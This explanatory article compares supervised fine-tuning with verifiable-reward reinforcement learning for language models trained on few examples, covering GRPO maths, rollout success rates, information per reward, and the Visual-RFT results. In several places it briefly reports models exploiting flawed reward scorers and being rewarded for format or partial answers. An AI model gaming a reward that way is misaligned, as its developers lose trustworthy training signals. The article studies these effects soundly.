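# Rule-Based Rewards or Supervised Fine-Tuning When Training Examples Are Few

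## Imitation, checked rewards and what counts as a training example

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by sampling one token at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training that adapts the model to a task, such as solving arithmetic problems or turning invoices into structured records. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate finished outputs by making it more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts the task, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

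SFT is the simpler method, but somebody has to write the finished outputs, which RLVR can do without. Since late 2024, companies and researchers have also said that RLVR needs very few examples, a few dozen in some accounts. Whether that makes it the obvious choice when examples are scarce depends a good deal on what "example" means, and people use the word for several different things.

### One problem, trained on in two ways

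Mira buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 15 pencils. How many pencils are left?

To use this problem for SFT, someone has to supply a demonstration, which is a full target output, usually with the reasoning as well as the answer: "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 15 = 69, so 69 pencils are left." The training code runs the model over the problem and the demonstration and reads off, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For a prompt x and a target y of |y| tokens,

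$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π_θ is the model with its current weights θ, and y_{<t} stands for the target tokens before position t. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. One at 0.5 adds 0.7 and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so most of the correction comes from tokens that the model had rated unlikely.

This formula doesn't check the arithmetic, so a demonstration that ended in 68 would make the model more likely to write 68. It also gives no credit for a different but equally good solution, because it contains only the demonstrator's wording. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add the practical objection that good demonstrations are expensive and slow to collect.

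RLVR on the same problem needs the number 69 and a verifier, a program that scores an output. Here the verifier compares the final number in the output with 69. Much of the work on small data uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In GRPO, the model writes several independent solutions, called rollouts, to the same problem. Suppose one of four rollouts reaches 69, another answers 84 because it doesn't subtract the pencils given away, and the other two make multiplication errors. The verifier returns the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0.

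GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, which is the distance of that reward from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The average of the four rewards is 0.25 and their population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, gives +1.5 and −0.5.) Correct rollouts get larger advantages when they are rarer. If a fraction p of the group is correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((1−p)/p), so a single success among sixteen would get +3.87. If all the rewards are equal, whether the model got everything right or everything wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides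 no learning signal for GRPO.

Next comes the update. Every token in a rollout receives the advantage of the whole rollout. This is cruder than it may sound: the rollout that answered 84 did its multiplication correctly, and training makes that correct line less likely along with the rest. The hope is that over many groups the good steps turn up more often in winning rollouts than in losing ones, so that the errors cancel. In the form that DeepSeek later used, GRPO maximizes

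$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where ρ_i is the probability that the model now gives to rollout i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the rollout.

The clip limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the model. With ε = 0.2, the correct pencil solution stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%, and a wrong one stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. The limit matters because the code often makes several updates from the same batch, and by the later updates the model has changed since it generated the rollouts. The choice of ε varies a lot. For one stage of its R1 model, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which hardly clips at all, reasoning that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens.

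The β term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the penalty as a guard against a flawed reward, because without it the model may produce outputs that exploit the scorer's weaknesses. A program that compares two integers has fewer weaknesses than a neural network trained to predict what people like, which is one reason to treat the penalty as optional in RLVR. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, and DeepSeek's later R1-Zero run used 0.001.

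GRPO takes less computation than its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the group's average reward. The saving is unrelated to how many examples training needs. *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions, with 64 rollouts for each, and scored the rollouts with a learned reward model; scoring by a program came later.

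SFT and GRPO use nearly the same mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write both gradients as the direction that makes a token more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the coefficient is 1 for every token and the text comes from a demonstrator. In GRPO, the coefficient depends on the advantage, which can be negative, and the text comes from the model. An intermediate method runs SFT on the model's own solutions after a checker has removed the wrong ones. The methods therefore differ in who writes the text and in whether training can make bad text less likely. Both differences matter when examples are few. Only a demonstration can contain a step that the model would never have found. But one problem can yield as many new rollouts as the budget allows, while each further pass over a demonstration reuses the same text.

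### Rewards for the answer and rewards for the layout

The pencil verifier pays for one thing, the right number. Many runs pay for a second. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The company took a pretrained model and applied GRPO to it directly, with no SFT stage in between, and calculated the reward as a plain sum:

$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{accuracy}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

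The accuracy reward depended on whether the answer was right. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could find it and compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The format reward depended only on the structure of the output, and R1-Zero earned it by placing its reasoning between designated tags. The two rewards had equal weight.

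Adding format rewards changes the advantages. Suppose the correct pencil solution and two of the wrong ones use the tags, and the last wrong one does not. With one point for a correct answer and one for the tags, the rewards are 2, 1, 1, 0 and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41, so two wrong answers avoid a negative advantage because they have the right layout. If all four answers are wrong and only one has the tags, that one gets the full +1.73. The model then learns the layout from a group in which it solved nothing.

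DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in this run because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. Over the run, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Other RLVR experiments reward different things. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded only the correct answer in its main runs. *Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to draw boxes around objects in pictures and gave partial credit for how far each box overlapped the true one, with further rewards for well-judged confidence and for format. Two papers can therefore both report a gain "from RLVR" after rewarding different behavior. OpenAI's "Rule Based Rewards" have a similar name but are a different method. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*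 (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) developed them to control how a chatbot refuses requests, using a language model as the grader.

### Demonstrations, answers and checkers

The pencil problem can come with a worked solution or with only the number 69, which is an answer-only label. A worked solution includes the answer, so anyone with demonstrations can remove the reasoning and run RLVR on the answers that remain. Answer-only labels are harder to use for SFT, because the model has only "69" to imitate and learns to output a number without working it out.

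Some tasks need no label. If the problem is "use 3, 5 and 7 once each to make 26", a short program can check that the model's expression equals 26 and uses each number once. It would accept 3 × 7 + 5 without having that solution stored. The supervision consists of a verifier and a supply of prompts, which a second program can generate.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the Allen Institute for AI's complete published recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, used both answer labels and label-free checks. Half of the 29,946 prompts in its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) stage were school and competition mathematics problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. For these, the verifier compared the model's final answer with a stored one. The other half were ordinary instructions with a checkable constraint, such as a length limit. These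 had no reference answer, so a small function tested whether the output met the constraint.

Rewards that need no labels take little work to set up, but they cover fewer tasks. A function that counts words doesn't measure whether the text is any good, and the arithmetic puzzle works only because checking a solution is so much easier than finding one. Most tasks that people want to fine-tune for can't be checked without labels. For an invoice reader, for example, someone has to supply the correct total. Test suites for code fall somewhere in between, because someone has to write the tests but not the solution, and for a hard problem writing the tests may take nearly as long.

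An experiment that compares SFT on 1,000 demonstrations with RLVR on 1,000 answers uses the same number of problems for both, but the demonstrations contain far more information per problem and take far more human work to produce. If SFT does better, the reason may be the demonstrations rather than the training method. Training both methods on answers alone removes this difference, but it also leaves SFT without the demonstrations it is good at using.

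### Few prompts, few labels or few rollouts

For SFT, "small data" means few demonstrations, each consisting of one prompt and one label. The model generates no text during training, and the compute required grows with the number of demonstrations and how often training repeats them. An RLVR run can be tiny by one measure and huge by another, because the number of distinct prompts, the number of labels that somebody had to supply, and the number of rollouts that the model generates and the verifier scores can all differ.

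In the extreme case, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model on a single problem. They copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled 8 rollouts for each copy, or 1,024 rollouts per step. With their best-known problem, the model began to overfit only after about 1,400 steps, or about 1.4 million attempts. By then its accuracy on MATH500, a standard test of 500 competition problems, had risen from 36.0% to as much as 73.6%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends this idea with one specially designed problem that also improves results in physics, chemistry and biology.

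| Run | Distinct prompts | Supervision | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yang and colleagues, one problem | 1 | 1 answer | about 1.4 million before overfitting |
| Lambert and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | 29,946 | 14,973 answers; constraint checkers for the rest | up to 100,000 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, the R1-Zero run | about 208,000 | answers and test cases | about 5.3 million |

The figures for R1-Zero are calculated from its settings of 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question for 10,400 steps, which DeepSeek says came to 1.6 passes through the data. The run on a single problem used roughly fourteen times as many rollouts as the Tülu 3 run on nearly thirty thousand problems. The compute per rollout also varies. DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero up to 32,768 tokens per rollout for most of the run and twice that at the end, whereas Wang, Yang and colleagues capped theirs at 3,072.

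Which measure matters depends on what is in short supply. A hospital with forty confirmed cases of a rare disease is short of prompts, and it can't get more this year however much it spends. A law firm may have ten thousand documents but only one partner with a free afternoon to mark them up, so it is short of labels. A student with a single graphics card is short of rollouts, and a method that needs only one problem but a million attempts at it doesn't help. Most of the enthusiasm about RLVR and small data concerns prompts and labels. When rollouts are scarce, SFT has the advantage because it uses none.

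### Where the small-data claim came from

The name RLVR comes from Tülu 3, published in November 2024. Lambert and colleagues started from reinforcement learning from human feedback and replaced the learned preference model that scores outputs with a verification function, which gave 10 points for a correct output and 0 for any other. They trained against this reward with PPO as the last stage, after SFT and preference training. On their 8-billion-parameter model, this stage raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6, MATH from 42.0 to 43.7, and the average over all their tests from 64.4 to 64.8. The project was not trying to limit the number of training examples, and these modest gains came from using the full training sets of both benchmarks.

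The "few dozen" figure came a month later, in OpenAI's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, a video from its December 2024 series of product announcements. Company staff presented a service that would let customers train OpenAI's reasoning models against their own grader, and said a model could learn to reason in new ways about a specialist field "with as little as a few dozen examples". The service began as a research program. According to Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*, a newsletter article on the launch, customers had to bring training data, a grader, and separate validation data to catch overfitting. The validation data already raises the number of examples needed somewhat above a few dozen.

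OpenAI's developer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, is more careful than the video. It recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples to test whether the method is useful before investing in a large dataset, and it accepts training files of up to 50,000 examples. The famous figure is therefore the size of a trial. The guide also restricts the service to reasoning models, which can already work through a problem at length before they see a customer's first example. A few dozen examples may well be enough to steer an ability the model already has, but that would tell us little about how many it takes to build one. The grader is also not always a program in the RLVR sense. In the guide's worked example, half of the score comes from a string comparison and the other half from a language model's rating of an explanation.

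*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, described a training method that others could copy. Its R1-Zero model showed that a strong pretrained model could learn to reason at length from checked answers, without demonstrations. (For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek first ran a short SFT stage, called a cold start, on thousands of examples.) But DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 208,000 questions, so the result is no evidence that a model can learn this way from only a few questions, though it is good evidence that demonstrations can be left out.

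Within weeks, *Visual-RFT*, by Liu, Sun and colleagues, had merged the two ideas. It opens by saying that reinforcement fine-tuning needs "merely dozens to thousands of samples", and it names data efficiency as a primary difference from SFT. Its source for the number is the web form for OpenAI's research program, which describes a product and reports no experiment. The paper does go on to test the idea itself, on images with very few labeled examples.

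OpenAI is now withdrawing that product. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company closed fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs only until January 6, 2027. The one model that the guide lists for reinforcement fine-tuning, o4-mini, was due to shut down on October 23, 2026, so even those customers may have nothing left to train this way. Nothing in the notices suggests that the method had failed. Microsoft (2026) was still extending reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to more regions of its cloud in April, and in February Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), had opened a similar service for models whose weights anyone can download, including Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. AWS advertises the service as learning from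 "a small set of prompts" but doesn't give a number.

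## Testing whether the model succeeds often enough to learn from a reward

Anyone considering one of these services, or a run on their own hardware, can do a cheap test first. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same reward, so training needs prompts that the untrained model solves only some of the time. The test is to sample the untrained model several times on each prompt, run the verifier on the outputs and record the share that pass, p.

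With a 0/1 reward, the G rollouts in a group all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. What remains is the chance of a mixed group, meaning one whose rewards differ:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate p | Mixed, groups of 8 | Mixed, groups of 64 | Mixed, groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% | over 99% |
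| 0.1 | 57% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 57% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 47% | 92% |

Suppose a model solves each of 100 prompts 1% of the time. One pass through the data in groups of 8 takes 800 rollouts. About eight rollouts succeed, and only about eight of the 100 groups change the model. The other 92 take just as much compute to generate. At a 5% success rate, about 34 groups are useful, and at 50% nearly all are. The number falls again at higher success rates, because a prompt the model solves 99% of the time is as unlikely to produce a useful group as one it solves 1% of the time. Successful training therefore leaves fewer useful prompts, which is a bigger problem with 100 prompts than with 100,000.

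The test has to measure the success rate on each prompt separately, because datasets with the same average can have very different numbers of mixed groups. If the model solves each of 100 prompts 10% of the time, about 57 groups are mixed. If it always solves ten of them and never solves the other ninety, the average is still 10% but no group is mixed. For any given average, the number of mixed groups is highest when all prompts have the same success rate.

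The test also needs more than a handful of samples per prompt. A model that solves a prompt 31% of the time will still fail eight times in a row about once in twenty tries. A model with a 4.6% success rate is about as likely to fail 64 times in a row, and one with a 1.2% rate to fail 256 times. Taking 64 samples for each of 100 prompts means 6,400 rollouts, as many as eight training passes over those prompts in groups of 8. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave the model 256 attempts at each problem, repeated this with three random seeds, and sorted the problems by when the first correct answer appeared: at once, within 8 attempts, within 32, within 256, or never.

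A low p may be caused by the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing a wordy system prompt with a minimal one raised the untrained model's accuracy 6.6-fold, and that choosing the best of twelve further wordings raised it again by a factor of about 1.7. It makes sense to try other prompts before giving up on RLVR or paying for demonstrations.

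In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on five kinds of puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model whose initial success rates were between 1% and 5%. Its success rate rose from 1.3% to 53.3% on sorting words alphabetically, but only from 1.3% to 6.0% on matrix manipulation. So a model can learn from a starting rate near 1%, but that rate is a poor predictor of how much it will improve. These puzzles were also generated by a program in unlimited supply, so training could keep drawing new ones that happened to be easy, which someone with 100 fixed prompts can't count on.

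### How much information a reward carries

A worked solution gives the model something to learn from even at p = 0, and information theory offers a rough way to compare the two kinds of example. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, the average information in its 0/1 reward is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

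A pass/fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when the model's probability of success is p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.1, and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, a prediction of failure is right 99 times out of 100, so the result is rarely a surprise.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why training can't get around this limit. In GRPO and its relatives, the advantage is the only part of the update that carries information about the task, because everything else depends only on the model and on what the model wrote. The advantage provides roughly one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. In SFT, each token of the demonstration is a separate correction, and typical training text carries about one bit per token. The paper's mathematics run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, which provides at most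 about 320,000 bits. By the same estimate, 1,000 worked solutions of 320 tokens each also contain about 320,000 bits.

The company's experiments give some support for this. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. In reinforcement learning, training about 3 million added weights worked as well as training the whole model. In SFT on large datasets, small LoRAs fell behind full training once they ran out of capacity, which is expected if demonstrations contain far more information to store.

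The comparison is rough, though, because much of the information in a demonstration concerns the demonstrator's wording, while a reward bit is only about whether the answer was right. This difference probably helps explain why reinforcement learning succeeds when it gets one number from a rollout of perhaps hundreds of thousands of tokens, which is the puzzle in a researcher's blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026).

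RLVR can also compensate with more rollouts, as the run on a single problem did with 1.4 million, but only up to a point. At p = 0.01, a success carries log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, but takes 100 rollouts on average to find, so the yield per rollout is still small, as the blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out. Rollouts on the same prompt also become predictable once the model has learned to solve it, and no number of them covers a kind of problem that the dataset leaves out. At p = 0, the reward contains no information, so more sampling doesn't help. This may be one reason why weaker vision-language models have tended to gain more from SFT.

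### Larger groups, discarded groups and partial credit

The obvious remedy for uniform groups is to make them larger. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) report that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model solved 26.5% of a set of training problems with one attempt each, but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts, so most of the problems that seemed too hard had just been sampled too few times.

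A larger group doesn't yield more successes per rollout, however. At p = 0.01, one group of 64 and eight groups of 8 both have a 47% chance of containing at least one success. With a small dataset, training returns to each prompt many times, so eight visits of 8 rollouts yield about as many successes as one visit of 64, as long as the model hasn't changed much in between. A better approach, used in *Reinforce-Ada*, is to distribute rollouts unevenly across prompts. One version keeps sampling a prompt until it has enough correct answers, so hard prompts get more attempts and easy ones fewer. Xiong and colleagues report that training converged up to twice as fast for the same number of rollouts.

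*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a different method called dynamic sampling. It discards every uniform group and draws more prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. Without this step, the number of useful groups in a batch shrinks as the model improves, and the updates become noisier. Adding dynamic sampling to the recipe's other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50. Generating the discarded rollouts takes extra computation, but the model needed fewer steps, so training took about as long as it did without dynamic sampling.

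They had about 17,000 prompts. With only 100 prompts at p = 0.01, filling a batch of 64 mixed groups would take about 830 groups of 8, or more than eight passes through the dataset for one update. Dynamic sampling only keeps useless groups out of the batch. Xiong and colleagues add that a filter that keeps discarding the hardest prompts prevents the model from learning them. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) modifies DAPO to give more weight to the rare correct answers on such prompts, which helps only if the model produces some.

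Partial credit can provide a training signal when no attempt fully succeeds. If one program passes two of five tests and another passes none, their rewards differ even though both programs are wrong. Agashe and colleagues used such a reward to teach a model Q, an unusual programming language for financial databases, from 542 problems. The untrained model solved none of the test problems, so a reward for complete solutions alone would have given it almost nothing to learn from. After GRPO with partial credit, 89.1% of its programs were valid Q and it passed 27.3% of the tests, but it fully solved only 5.0% of the problems. A second run with the same reward also put solved examples before some prompts early in training, and that model fully solved 26.3%, so most of the progress towards complete solutions needed more than partial credit.

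Partial credit may also lead training to favor reliably incomplete answers, a risk that *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) analyzes formally. In one of its examples, the model has to write a three-item list that names Paris and avoids the word "travel", and an answer that meets two of these three requirements scores 2/3. In the paper's analysis, the harm grows with the gap between the partial score and the strict one. But averaging several judgments reduces the noise of an unreliable grader, which in the paper is a language model. Unit tests have little noise, so a programmer who rewards each passed test gets a denser signal and the bias toward incomplete answers, but little noise reduction.

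### A small model learning to search

Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards in a search-agent experiment and kept everything else the same. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using GRPO with groups of five. The first reward gave 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The second was token-F1, which gives credit for shared words: "President Barack Obama" scores 0.8 if the reference is "Barack Obama". The third was token-F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. They trained with each reward three times, using different random seeds.

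| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-F1 with format minimum | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| Token-F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match only | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

The scores are the average share of exact matches on seven question-answering benchmarks, at the best checkpoint within the first 180 steps. Every reward raised the score above the untrained model's 0.092. But the exact-match reward scored lowest with every seed, even though the table measures exact matches.

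The suggested explanation is that in most groups, every rollout earned the same exact-match reward. Early in training, only 4.5 to 4.8% of rollouts matched exactly, so at most about 22% of groups of five could contain both matches and failures. Token-F1 can still rank rollouts that don't match exactly. Jayadas and colleagues couldn't confirm this explanation because they didn't record the spread of rewards within groups, but the exact-match runs did have the smallest gradients, which is consistent with it. On questions that needed several facts, the exact-match models also gave up or ran out of space in 22.8% of attempts, compared with 12.7% with token-F1 and 5.0% with the format minimum.

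If the rewards made no difference, a reward named in advance would come last with all three seeds one time in 27. The result is therefore only suggestive, especially since the researchers chose each checkpoint on the same benchmarks that they report. When the runs continued to their full lengths, which differed, exact match came last with only two of the three seeds. The researchers did not try larger groups or SFT. An earlier study that they cite, with models of 3 billion parameters and up, found instead that token-F1 did worse than exact match because the model stopped giving answers. Partial credit is worth trying when exact successes are rare, but someone has to read the outputs to check that the model is still giving answers.

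### New ability or more frequent success

If RLVR can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally, it may not teach the model anything new. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual problems. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher before RLVR than after it at k = 128. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell. Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt from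 8 to 32 helped only slightly. They conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent and loses some rare ones, whereas SFT on a stronger model's solutions extends the range of problems a model can solve.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. This is a fair objection, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a success only if the written reasoning is also correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which they attribute to training on a different kind of problem.

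Lucky guessing can't fully explain the crossover, because Yue and colleagues also found it in programming, where passing every test by accident is nearly impossible. They also read the untrained model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 problems. These samples are small, but people checked them, whereas Wen and colleagues relied mostly on an 8-billion-parameter language model as the judge.

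A better objection came in 2026. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem with one success in eight rollouts already has an estimated pass@256 of practically 100%. More training on it can't raise that number, but can narrow the range of solutions that the model tries. In their run, the average over two hard benchmarks showed this clearly: between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, pass@1 crept from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A falling total can therefore hide real gains. Some problems that the model had failed 256 times did become solvable, though it lost a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on difficult benchmarks. (Plain GRPO couldn't do this, since such groups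 have zero advantage. A penalty for wrong answers can still change the model if the algorithm doesn't subtract the group average.)

The distinction between new solutions and more frequent ones may also be less sharp than it sounds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that long solutions fail because the chance of error compounds with each step. On a 50-step problem, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds about once in 13. Training that only makes existing steps more reliable can therefore let a model solve a problem that it would almost certainly have failed in any realistic test. This is a reason to include shorter problems in a small dataset, so that the model can practice the same steps.

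Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that have no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a significant role by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the distribution of the model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors, which could be true alongside the first finding.

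Ordinary RLVR adds little on problems that the model almost never solves, though the claim that it can never add ability looks too strong. Across five models, Cai and colleagues found that it lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. When they first gave the model a stronger model's solutions to 20 carefully chosen problems in each of three rounds, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the untrained model's. If all 256 attempts at a problem fail, a few demonstrations are likely to be a better use of effort than more rollouts.

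Whether the lost solutions matter depends on how the model is used. An invoice reader that gets one attempt per document needs a high pass@1. A programming tool that can write fifty candidates and run the tests on each may perform worse after training, even if its first attempts have improved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the untrained model could solve and the trained one can't. Anyone who saved the results of the initial test can find these problems by rerunning the test after training and comparing the results.

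## When the few labels are final answers only

Many small datasets give only the final answer for each example, such as a few hundred photographs labeled with the species name, or invoices with the correct totals. The owner can train a model to imitate those answers (SFT) or use them to check the model's rollouts (RLVR). Most experiments comparing the two favor RLVR, some by a very large margin. The credibility of that margin depends on what the researchers gave the SFT model to imitate and how well they trained it.

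### Naming a flower after one photograph

The widest gap comes from *Visual-RFT*, in which Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that takes images and text, to name what a photograph shows. They used four standard collections: 102 kinds of flower, 37 breeds of cat and dog, 100 aircraft variants, and 196 kinds of car, labeled by make, model and year. With one photograph per class, each training set held 37 to 196 images.

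For RLVR, the prompt required reasoning inside one pair of tags and a name inside another. Each rollout received one point for the right name and one for the right format. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the four collections.

| Photographs per class | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| 1 | 51.7 | 80.3 |
| 2 | 58.8 | 83.5 |
| 4 | 55.6 | 81.9 |
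| 8 | 60.3 | 85.1 |
| 16 | 64.0 | 85.3 |

RLVR with one photograph per class scored 16 points higher than SFT with sixteen. Fifteen more photographs per class added only 5 points to RLVR's score, so most of its gain came from the first. This suggests that training mostly brought out names the model already knew, rather than teaching it what each flower looks like.

The SFT average combines very different results. With one photograph per class, SFT raised accuracy on aircraft from 45.9% to 65.3% and slightly improved it on flowers. But accuracy fell from 66.4% to 54.7% on pets and from 56.8% to 30.0% on cars, where RLVR reached 93.8%.

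### What the SFT model had to imitate

The SFT model had only names to imitate. The paper describes SFT as imitation of ground-truth answers, and on the project's code page Liu and colleagues tell users to convert the same dataset into the format of a standard SFT program. Each example in that dataset has an image, a question and a solution, but no reasoning.

It is less clear whether both methods trained for equally long. The paper reports equal numbers of steps for its object-finding tasks, but doesn't give the number of SFT steps for classification. Equal steps wouldn't mean equal computation, because only RLVR generates rollouts. With the batch settings in the project's example script, each RLVR step covers 16 prompts and 128 rollouts, so the 200 steps that the code page recommends for a few hundred examples come to 25,600 rollouts.

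A better SFT run removes most of the gap. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) fine-tuned the same model on the same training sets of four photographs per class, but used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed. They list the earlier SFT run as training all the weights on answers only.

| Training | Aircraft | Flowers | Cars | Pets | Average |
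|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt asks for reasoning | 45.9 | 54.8 | 56.8 | 66.4 | 56.0 |
| None, prompt asks for the answer only | 47.5 | 55.7 | 82.6 | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| SFT on names, all weights (original run) | 67.9 | 58.5 | 40.5 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| SFT on names, LoRA | 78.3 | 74.8 | 80.0 | 87.6 | 80.2 |
| RLVR, LoRA | 75.6 | 74.1 | 95.7 | 86.0 | 82.9 |

SFT on the same bare names now scores 80.2% instead of 55.6%, and RLVR's lead shrinks from 26 points to less than 3. SFT is ahead on three of the four collections, by 0.7 to 2.7 points, so RLVR's whole lead comes from the fourth, which is cars. Leads of a point or two from single runs don't mean much. Zhu and colleagues credit LoRA for SFT's improvement, but the learning rate, the number of steps or the prompt may also have changed, so the cause isn't certain. Still, the original SFT result is clearly a poor measure of what SFT can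 do with 400 labeled photographs.

Asking the untrained model for the answer without reasoning raises its accuracy on the cars from 56.8% to 82.6%. That is 26 of the 37 points that RLVR gained by training on one photograph of each car.

The scoring may also explain why SFT does worst, relative to RLVR, on the one collection with long and very specific labels. Zhu and colleagues accept an answer if it contains the label or if the label contains it. For a car labeled "2007 Dodge Dakota Club Cab", the answer "Dodge Dakota" is therefore correct, and so is "Dodge". A model that imitates full labels learns to include a year and a body style, which it can get wrong, while a vaguer answer avoids that risk. Rescoring both models' answers against the full label would show whether this explanation is right. Until someone does that, the 95.7% score doesn't show that the model can tell a 2007 Dodge from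 a 2008 one.

After the re-run, Liu and colleagues published an extended version, *Visual-RFT++*, which still reprints the original SFT classification scores, including the 55.6%. Its new material covers object detection and tool use.

### Drawing boxes

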